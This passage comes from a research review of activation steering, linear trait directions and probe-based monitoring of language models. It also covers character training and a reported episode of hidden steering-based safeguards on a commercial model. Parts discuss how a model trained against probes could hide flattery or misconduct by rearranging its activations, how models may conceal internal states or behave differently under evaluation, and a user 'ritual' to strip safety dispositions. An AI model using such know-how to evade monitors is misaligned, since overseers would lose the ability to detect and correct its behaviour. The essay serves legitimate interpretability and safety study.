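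No one has yet shown that a model represents a character trait as a circle. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them. A trait could more plausibly need several directions because it has several parts. Nadaf removed a set of directions, rather than just one, to prevent emergent misalignment. Such a set is still linear in a broad sense, because researchers can add and remove its directions, but no single setting controls it.

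### How far each claim of linearity holds

Researchers can often read a trait or an emotion from a direction, at least in a specific model and layer. Directions for the Big Five separated adjectives that were not used to fit them, and an axis for pleasantness appears in every model where these groups looked for it. But a reading seldom shows that the direction represents only that trait. A high honesty projection may partly reflect helpfulness, and a low projection onto the Assistant Axis could come from either an angel persona or a demon persona.

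Pushing along a direction can also change a trait, with evidence from many traits and models. This does not show that the model normally uses that direction, or that no other direction would work. The strict mathematical argument for this caution has gaps, but the experiments on risk-taking support a similar conclusion without it. Steering can also fail with directions that predict a trait well. Yap found two directions that predicted their traits equally well, but only one was effective for steering. For some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, a single direction has a strong effect, but researchers have to establish that separately for each trait.

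Most of the evidence suggests that traits affect one another when developers combine their directions. Trait directions overlap, and the side effects in Bhandari's study persisted after the overlap was removed. Zai's results show that adding directions is often a fair approximation, and the personality sliders show that careful adjustment can separate some traits well enough to be useful. A developer who makes a model warmer still has to test whether it has also become less honest.

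## How reliably steering works and what it costs

A vector can strengthen a trait on average and still weaken it in many individual answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that a vector's effect varied widely from one input to the next. Some of the variation came from biases unrelated to the behaviour, such as which answer option represented it. Vectors often carried over to new prompts, but for several concepts a reasonable change to the prompt made them fail. A developer who has tested a sycophancy vector on one set of questions therefore can't assume it will work on the questions users ask.

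### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun looked for the cause in the activations that researchers use to calculate the vectors. He worked with Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour or personality trait. For each set he calculated a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On average the vectors raised the probability of the answer that matched the behaviour or trait, but they lowered it on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on how he wrote the training prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets.

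Each training question gives one activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun found that vectors worked better, and less often had the opposite of the intended effect, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions.

Suppose two questions give the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each has length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3 because the second numbers cancel. Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the average, which equals the average's length divided by the difference's length. In the sets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector, so their typical cosine similarity with it was around 0.5. In the hardest sets, they were more than four times as long, so the similarity was below about 0.25. For many questions in those sets, the vector is a poor guide to how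 the two answers differ.

Braun found no sign that the differences vary so much in size that any single steering strength would be too weak for some questions and too strong for others. Relative to their average, the sizes varied about as much in the easy sets as in the hard ones, though the differences were larger overall in the easy sets.

Developers may not be able to make a vector more reliable by making its training differences agree. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples that asked for the behaviour. Several brought the differences much closer together, but none clearly improved steering. Agreement therefore seems to be more a reflection of how the model represents a behaviour than something developers can fix by rewriting prompts. However, he tested every vector on the same plain question format, which may have favoured vectors trained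 on that format.

The seven kinds of prompt also gave different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but a behaviour that was easy to steer with one kind was usually easy to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single fixed shift is too simple for some behaviours. His evidence is correlations from one older model choosing between two answers, so it may not apply to long conversations with newer models.

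### Steering compared with prompting

A developer who wants a warmer model can also just ask it to be warm. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. A language model judged each response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how closely it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

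score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept scores 2 for fluency, 2 for relevance and 1 for the concept, which gives 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is also 0, so a method can't do well by repeating the concept while ignoring the question.

The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it.

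| Method | Detection | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | Not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The usual subtraction was the best detector in the comparison, but its steering score was just over a quarter of prompting's. The researchers chose the best steering strength separately for each concept, so a poorly chosen strength doesn't explain the gap.

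*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes AxBench's low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. For research on character, AxBench's choice of concepts is a bigger limitation. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features, and acknowledge that these labels often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticises the concepts as too fine-grained. AxBench therefore tests whether a method can make a model mention a specific topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, more than whether it can instil a trait such as honesty.

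Steering compares better for traits. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For four of their five categories, the table gives the average score out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed the intended behaviour.

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
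| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering adjusts dispositions but can't supply knowledge. To imitate Marie Curie, a model has to draw on facts about her life, and a vector may change the model's style without bringing up those facts. This fits Turner's early expectation that steering would select from what a model already has.

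Steering produced less coherent and less relevant responses than prompting, which the trait scores don't measure. Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompted responses. A model can score highly for extraversion while barely answering the question. The paper is also inconsistent about personality. In its account of the tests of steering strength, personality traits peak lower than character types and writing styles, but in the main comparison they have the highest steering score.

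The distance between the positive and negative examples also did not predict which vectors would work. Across the 50 behaviours, it had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). This is compatible with Braun's main finding, which is about the direction of the differences, not their size.

### Why a small increase can have a sudden effect

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, the intended behaviour typically strengthened, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the initial rise in the behaviour.

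One account treats a model's answer as a probabilistic inference about which of two concepts applies, such as a neutral assistant or a person who thinks life is meaningless. Examples in the prompt are evidence for one concept or the other. Steering changes how probable each concept is before the examples are considered, so steering toward a concept reduces the number of examples needed to get answers that fit it.

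The account uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a concept divided by the probability of the alternative. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%. In the fitted model, the contributions simply add up:

log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants a, γ and α come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour, and α makes each further example count for less.

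Suppose that the log-odds of a persona start at −4 and each step of steering adds 2.

| Steps of steering | Log-odds | Probability of the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% |

Every step is the same size, but the first adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. A developer who tried one step and saw little change might not expect the next to have a much larger effect.

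The same arithmetic applies to steering combined with a prompt. Suppose that N examples of the persona add 0.5√N to the log-odds. Without steering, the persona reaches 50% after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. With one step of steering, it needs 16, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. So a vector that seems weak in short tests may have a large effect once a conversation contains enough other material that favors the persona.

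Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model whether it would make various statements, with up to 128 answered examples in the prompt. For five personas, the formula's predictions at steering strengths not used to fit it had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not (correlation 0.97).

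This would explain why Frising and Balcells could not make a model less extraverted when the prompt described an extravert. If the prompt has already moved the log-odds to 8, subtracting 4 still leaves a probability of 98%. The same explanation also fits the small gains that Zeng's group found for default traits in its audit.

The formula fails when steering is too strong, because it predicts that a persona will keep getting more likely, while traits actually fade at high strength. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages. It implies that a vector moves every answer in the same direction, but Braun found many that moved the wrong way. The researchers mainly tested yes-or-no answers, whose probabilities are easy to read off. The log-odds of warmth in a long conversation are harder to measure.

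### Changes nobody asked for

Steering can make a model's output less coherent, and this is the easiest side effect to notice. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as steering got stronger, whichever method was used, and Anthropic found that subtracting persona vectors lowered a model's general knowledge score. Harmless steering can also weaken a model's safeguards. Changes in other behaviour are harder to catch because a developer has to think to test for them.

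*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to count these changes. The researchers listed 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, and studied three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. In each model, 47 to 52 of the behaviours had a vector that worked reliably. The researchers applied each of these vectors at five strengths to prompts that included coding problems, angry complaints and requests for stories. They had another model score every answer for all 67 behaviours, then calculated how steeply each score rose or fell as the strength increased.

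Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. In the smallest model, a vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while one for detecting harmful intent affected 9. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, which is modest for a single behaviour but much larger than the change of about 0.007 points from random vectors.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Many vectors made answers either terser or more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation. A developer who steers for helpfulness may therefore also get longer explanations, whether or not the user wants them.

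The angle between two vectors is a poor predictor of side effects. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained only 23% of the variation. One reason is that the angle is the same whichever vector a developer applies, but the effects can differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour clearly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects in opposite directions.

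The researchers therefore built a forecast that doesn't require any steering. From ordinary text, they fitted a table W that estimates how activations at the steering layer turn into activations a few layers later. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast for a steering vector v is

predicted change = (Wv)·r

Suppose v is (1, 0) and the probe for conciseness is (0, 1). They are at right angles, so comparing their directions predicts no effect. But if W turns v into (0.6, −0.8), the forecast is −0.8, meaning that the vector will make answers less concise.

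For the strongest tenth of the predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The method was worse at predicting the size of an effect than a simple rule based on how much each behaviour usually changes under steering. Overall, the forecast and measured side effects correlated at 0.27 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at about 0.8 to 0.9.

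Forecasts this rough can help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace testing. The measurements also depend heavily on the model that did the scoring. A second model's scores largely agreed with the first's, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours.

### What better methods have achieved

Most of these failures involve the simplest form of steering, which adds one averaged vector at one layer with constant strength. Supporters can fairly reply that better methods exist.

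Some methods improve the vector itself. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* starts with the average activation for one trait minus the average across all the traits in the set. It keeps only the parts of this difference along which examples of the target trait vary more than examples of other traits. In one test, about 90% of the training examples for each concept came from a single topic. The unfiltered vector's score fell by 46% because it had mostly captured the topic, while the filtered vector's score fell by only 12%.

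The filtered vectors also beat short prompts on the Big Five personality traits in three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Counting only settings that kept the text fluent and relevant, the vectors scored 83.1 out of 100 against 75.2 for prompts in Llama, 86.3 against 85.8 in Qwen and 82.4 against 70.4 in Gemma. Prompting still did better on AxBench concepts. In conversations of 20 turns, the filtered vectors held their effect about as well as a system prompt, while other steering methods drifted. Together with the results from Bas and Novak, this suggests that steering competes best with prompting when the target is a trait rather than a topic. But a developer could probably write better prompts than the one-line instructions in this comparison.

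The choice of layer matters too. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* replaces trial and error with the Fisher ratio, which compares the gap between two groups of activations with the spread inside each group:

Fisher ratio = (difference between the group means)² / (sum of the group variances)

If the high and low examples of a trait have mean projections of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1 each, the ratio is 4/2, or 2. If each variance is 4, the ratio falls to 0.5. The method steers at the layer where the ratio is highest, and results got worse when the researchers left this step out. Braun found that a closely related measure predicted which behaviours were steerable, so the idea has some independent support. But a layer that is good for reading a trait isn't always good for changing it. The researchers used models with seven or eight billion parameters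 and limited answers to 20 tokens, so they learned little about personality over a long exchange.

Conditional methods leave answers that need no correction unchanged. Lu's group tested one such method, activation capping, on the default assistant character in models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The other tests of improved methods discussed here used much smaller models. Bas and Novak also mention conditional activation steering, which makes the intervention depend on context. Its developers introduced it to control refusals, so it is less relevant to character.

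The closest rival to prompting is a steering method that imitates it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured what a prompt does to a model's activations. They had a model write an answer after an instruction to be sycophantic, then ran it over the same answer with and without that instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering makes the same change at every word.

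They then trained a replacement for the prompt. At each word, it reads the activation h and decides how much of the vector z to add:

new activation = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z

Training sets w, b and z so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. If w·h + b is negative at some word, the method leaves that activation unchanged. If it is 2, the method adds 2αz.

The researchers tested this on the three main traits from Anthropic's work: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They set each method's strength so that its answers were about as coherent as prompted ones, then compared the average trait scores out of 100.

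| Model | Averaged vector, one layer | Trained vectors, every layer, fixed strength | Trained vectors, every layer, varying strength | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The ordinary averaged vector looks far worse here than in most demonstrations, because few demonstrations keep the steered model as coherent as a prompted one. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the vectors to imitate the prompt and applying them at every layer. Varying the steering strength from word to word made a clear difference with steering at a single layer, but added little with steering at every layer.

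This method also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 in the larger one. It scored higher because its answers included the concept more strongly, though in the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. It did not consistently match prompting on formatting instructions, such as the language or layout of an answer. Combining steering with a prompt worked better than the prompt alone, but made answers somewhat less coherent in several models.

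In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the two Gemma 2 models. As well as fluency and relevance, they measured knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having larger side effects overall. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, but lowered performance on the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. Its lead on AxBench therefore depends partly on which side effects the benchmark counts.

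Yang and colleagues also tested whether vectors found from English examples worked on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors often still had the intended effect, but the answers tended to be less fluent and less relevant than in English. A developer who checks only whether a trait appears on unfamiliar prompts would miss this. Steering still has an advantage over prompting when someone needs a very strong or adjustable effect, since a prompt has no setting for strength. However, the comparison used AxBench's narrow concepts, and steering might do better on traits.

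Apart from activation capping, these improved methods were tested only on models with up to nine billion parameters. Size may matter a great deal, because larger models follow instructions better. On AxBench, prompting scored 0.731 in the two-billion-parameter model and 1.075 in the nine-billion-parameter one. The method that imitates prompting still scored higher in both, but its lead shrank from 0.140 to 0.045. If that trend continues, prompting would overtake it in the much larger models that companies sell.

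## What linear traits would and would not do for alignment

Suppose the optimists are right, and a developer has a direction for every character trait, each of which reads the trait accurately and changes it by a predictable amount. The company that runs the customer-service model could then see how warm and patient the model was, and adjust both. It still wouldn't know whether the model would lie about a failed refund to close a complaint on time. Dependable control of values would also require the following:

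1. The directions cover the values that matter. A complete set of directions for tone could leave out the model's willingness to put a deadline ahead of a customer.
2. The model uses the directions when it decides. Otherwise the developer may be adjusting a proxy, which can stop working when the situation changes.
3. The directions keep working in new situations, including ones where more is at stake than in any test.
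4. The developer can change one value without changing others. A model that becomes more open about refunds shouldn't become more open about other customers' accounts.
5. The directions survive further training, since developers keep updating their models.

Any of these could fail even if every trait were a direction. For example, the evidence is mixed on whether probes and vectors still work after further training. A probe for preferences stopped working when Gilg's group trained a model to be a sadist, while OpenAI's toxic persona feature kept working after many kinds of bad training. Sofroniew and colleagues applied the same emotion vectors to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, and the readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts but only 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The vectors probably kept much of their meaning, though the researchers mostly assumed this.

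Some uses need less than others. A monitor, for example, only has to read a value.

### Whether goals and plans could be directions

A model's goals may be the hardest values to cover, especially those it pursues over a long task. A goal could plausibly be a direction, as a style can. A goal affects many decisions, so it helps if many layers can read it, and a direction is easy for them to read. Turner's "cheese vector" changed where a simulated mouse went without impairing its ability to navigate. The preference direction in Gemma influenced which tasks the model chose, both as the default assistant and when it played an evil character.

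A style shows in nearly every sentence, so researchers have plenty of examples to compare. But a long-term plan may have no visible effect until the model has an opportunity to carry it out, and developers may have no examples of it before then.

Plans also have an order, which is lost when vectors are added. Suppose "warn the customer" is the vector (3, 1) and "close the account" is (1, 2). Their sum is (4, 3) whichever comes first, although only warning first is fair to the customer. A model could preserve the order by using a separate direction for each action at each step. With ten actions and five steps, 50 directions could describe 100,000 plans. Researchers could read such a plan, but no single direction would mean "harmful plan", so they would have to work out which combinations were dangerous.

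A plan also need not be stored in any single activation. An agent that writes itself a to-do list can reread it at every step, and steering does not change what is already written. Reading the agent's notes may therefore reveal more about its plan than any probe of its activations.

Developers may not need a direction for every harmful plan, because such plans may share a motive such as malice or an intention to deceive. Targeting shared motives is probably the best hope for controlling goals with directions, and the toxic persona feature lends it some support. But this approach would miss a model that harms people while sincerely pursuing a badly chosen goal. Most steering experiments test single choices or short tasks, so they are weak evidence about goals that last for days.

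### Monitoring for rare misconduct

When misconduct is rare, most alarms are false, even from a probe much more accurate than the alarm based on the "desperate" vector. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations involve misconduct, a probe that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms.

| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
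| No alarm | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |

Only 0.94% of the alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same catch rate, the probe could raise a false alarm in only about one in every 10,500 harmless conversations.

Some of the false alarms would be systematic. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotion probes on records of a model's training tasks, most high readings came from role-play the task called for or emotional material in the prompt. A service that many novelists use could therefore produce far more false alarms than the developer expected from testing.

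A monitor's alarms are much more likely to be right when the problem is common. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to find made-up claims in long factual answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B. In one test on newly written answers, 85% of the alarms were right, although the probes caught only 56% of the made-up claims. If one conversation in five were bad, about 96% of the alarms from the imaginary probe above would be right, even though the probe itself would be no more accurate.

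A monitor whose alarms are nearly always false can still be worth having if people use it to decide which conversations to read, rather than to suspend users automatically. The 10,094 conversations with alarms include 95 bad ones, while a random sample of the same size would be expected to include about one. At five minutes each, reading the conversations with alarms would take about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the whole million.

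A second check can reduce the work further. Prasad and colleagues suggest running a probe that takes little compute on every conversation, and a checker that takes more compute where the probe's result is uncertain. Suppose a second check goes over all 10,094 alarms, keeps 90% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 86 bad conversations and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are right. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and the second adds little if both wrongly flag fiction.

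A developer could also track the total number of alarms to check whether an update had made a model worse, but this total is not very sensitive. If bad conversations rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, alarms would rise by only about 8%, from 10,094 to 10,940. A change in what users talk about could easily cause a similar rise.

The catch rate is also limited because a developer can measure it only on bad conversations that somebody has already found, and these may include too few from models that hide their misconduct well. The five missed conversations could also be the most dangerous ones.

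### When a probe becomes a training target

Once a probe can find bad behaviour, a developer may want to train the behaviour away. Preventative steering and the screening of training data use trait directions for this without penalising the model for its readings. The more direct approach is to add a penalty, as Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, did in one of their experiments. Training then tries to reduce

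total loss = prediction loss + λ × (probe's estimate of the bad behaviour)

where λ sets how much weight the probe gets.

Training a model to lower a probe's reading runs the risk described by Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target. Suppose a model flatters its user whenever two numbers in its activation add up to more than 5, and a probe reads only the first number. At (4, 2), the model flatters and the probe reads 4. Training could halve the reading by moving the activation to (2, 4), but the total would still be 6 and the model would still flatter.

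Training tends to favour whichever solution is easier. Suppose a model gains 3 points of reward for flattery, loses 5 if the flattery sets off a probe, and loses 1 by rearranging its activations to avoid detection. Hidden flattery then earns 2 points and honesty earns none, so training favours hiding. If flattery earned nothing, training would favour honesty. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly expects these methods to work best when a model can do well at its task without the bad behaviour, because the model then gains less by breaking the probe.

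Training a model against a probe has reduced harmful answers in some experiments but not in others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started with a Llama model and a Mistral model that complied with harmful requests. The training penalised activations that a probe classed as harmful, while a second term kept the models close to their original behaviour on ordinary requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common, with little loss of general ability.

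They also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against refitted probes for dishonesty. On prompts that pressure a model to contradict its own stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The probes were trained on examples in which a model was told to deceive, so the improvement carried over to a different situation. The larger gain from several probes suggests that one direction did not capture everything relevant to honesty.

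The harmfulness results were less tidy, because the trained models almost never refused openly. They often produced garbled text or treated the request as an innocent one. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained that a "bomb" dish is a delicious one and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. This answer is harmless, but few developers would choose it. A probe can penalise bad answers without specifying what the model should say instead.

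After training, new linear probes still distinguished harmful from harmless text, and honest from dishonest text, about as well as before. This is encouraging, but the main test used labelled examples from the same collections as the data for the probes used in training. It shows that the model still represented harm and dishonesty in text it read, but a monitor would also have to recognise the model's own misconduct when the model had learned to disguise it.

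Wehner and Fritz tried a gentler method on a small Gemma model that sometimes gave toxic replies to toxic comments. The model wrote several replies to each comment, and a probe or an ordinary text classifier picked the best and worst. Wehner and Fritz then trained the model to prefer the best reply to the worst. Afterwards, they measured how well new probes could detect toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

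| Judge of the replies | Toxic replies after training | Score of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. Training with the classifier reduced toxicity the most, but it also did the most damage to later probes, even though it used no probes. Leaving probes out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that they will work afterwards. Wehner and Fritz ran each version only once and describe the results as noisy.

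Another experiment trained the model on toxic comments and added the probe penalty directly. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less reliable, but new probes recovered most of the lost reliability.

Prasad's group, from the interpretability company Goodfire, protected its probes differently. The probes scored the model's corrections using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't improve its score by rearranging its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading activations in the frozen copy, but the researchers found no sign of this. The full system reduced made-up claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors on its own. The other 48 depended on a monitor that must keep running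 to find doubtful claims and prompt the model to correct them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The main argument against it is that developers need some tests they have never trained on. One commenter on Nanda's article calls interpretability a "held-out test set for alignment". Another fears that companies will use any technique that seems to work until someone proves it hides bad behaviour.

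Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that a model's internals may reveal things its outputs don't, such as whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test. His main worry is that training with regularly refitted probes could eventually produce a model that no simple probe can read. The refitting experiments found no such loss in small models, but longer training on a more capable model might produce one. A sensible precaution is to keep some probes and test situations out of training, and to check behaviour separately.

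Sofroniew and colleagues warn of a related danger that doesn't involve training on probes. A model penalised for expressing negative emotions may keep the internal pattern and learn to conceal it. They think this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty, as in emergent misalignment. Removing the internal pattern could also do harm, because a model that never registers alarm might fail to respond to something alarming. They suggest training models to mention emotional considerations in their reasoning when relevant.

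Probe readings of a model's internal states can already differ from what the model expresses. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, which it released to selected partners in June 2026, and found negative internal states that the model did not express. Some appeared to be adversarial, as when a user led the model through a "ritual" for giving up its safety dispositions. Anthropic said it would prefer the model to express such states. Penalising their expression would make these cases harder to notice in the text, and a developer who also penalised the probe readings could lose the probes as a way of finding them.

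### Steering a model or training its character

Steering in deployment is the most demanding of the three uses, because a mistake directly changes what users receive. It is also the quickest, because a developer who finds that a model has become too flattering could subtract a vector for flattery the same day, adjust its strength later and remove it once a retrained model is ready. This temporary repair needs to work only for one fault in one version of the model.

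Steering's temporary effect is also useful in testing. Anthropic inhibited Mythos 5's internal representations of being evaluated, which helps to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The researchers wanted to know how the model would act if it didn't assume it was being tested, so they didn't need a lasting change.

The same features are weaknesses when the goal is a permanent change of character. The effect lasts only while the developer applies the vector, and anyone running their own copy of the weights can leave the vector out. Steering a trait also has the inconsistent results and side effects of steering in general. Some models can notice steering or recover from it partway through a response, so a developer can't assume that its effect will persist.

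The main alternative is to train the character into the weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of a method that AI companies already used privately. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a saboteur. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained a smaller model to prefer these answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it further on this text.

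To see what had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. Another model then identified the trait from the reply, so the test didn't rely on the models' descriptions of themselves. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after it, which means the models had acquired much the same character.

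The trained characters held up better against attempts to make the model drop its role than characters produced by steering or a system prompt. Their answers were more coherent and less exaggerated, with little or no loss on common benchmarks. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also reports that, in the Mistral model, probe training balanced safety and general ability better than either of two steering methods, regardless of the number of examples used.

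Training can also make more selective changes than adding a fixed vector can. Sofroniew's group found that post-training left Sonnet 4.5's preferences mostly similar but reduced its preference for misaligned and unsafe activities. Adding the same vector to every activation would be a clumsy way to change only those preferences.

But Maiya's method also worked for the saboteur, so a durable character isn't necessarily a good one. Most of the traits in the test describe manners more than values, and all the models had eight billion parameters or fewer. When asked where to buy steroids, a caring model and a sarcastic one both declined, in different tones. The study doesn't show what either would do if honesty conflicted with finishing a task. Later training can also undo a trained character, as emergent misalignment shows.

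Correcting a character trained into the weights takes longer than removing a steering vector. But everyone who uses the model gets the same weights, so outside researchers can test the same character that the public will use. With steering, a developer can change the character for only some users or requests, and outsiders may not know when it is on.

### Who sets the directions and who knows about them

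Anthropic faced this question when it released Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. The model's original system card described safeguards that would make it less useful for building advanced language models, including for work on large-scale training systems or AI chip design. Willison (2026) quotes the card as saying that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" and would work through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", the last of which retrains a small part of a model. For cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, users would see that a less capable model had taken over.

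Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic's wording doesn't show how often the safeguards used steering. They targeted the model's competence rather than its character, but a developer could also use steering to make a model more deferential or more positive about the developer's own products.

The stated purpose of the limits was to avoid helping other developers build powerful systems without equally strong protections. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the limits, since its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported objections from open-source researchers and from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers behind *Open Character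 Training*, called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was restricting.

Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. According to the revised card, dated June 11, Anthropic has replaced the safeguards with classifiers that detect such requests. In the company's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly receive a refusal with a reason, unless they choose to have another model answer. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether.

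The practical argument for secrecy was that people can test a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so the developer has to make it broader, and it then interrupts more harmless work. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning but thinks it leaves out the harm to everyone else. He argues that it would be much worse for 3% of requests to come from people who worry that Claude is secretly holding back than for 0.3% of requests to be openly switched to another model. He also points out that every AI company restricts its models in ways users can't see. Steering can be harder to detect than most of these restrictions because it can apply to a single request and leave no trace in the text.

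Early prototypes of the hidden safeguards also caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic, which tracked distress with probes as well as outward signs, found no increase with the version it launched. When its staff showed Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguards, the model raised concerns, and it later preferred the visible safeguards that replaced them.

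Outsiders would have struggled to discover this without the card. With the safeguards affecting 0.03% of traffic, someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would expect fewer than one to be affected. Even a researcher who asked about an affected subject would have seen only a weaker answer, with no way to tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had steered it.
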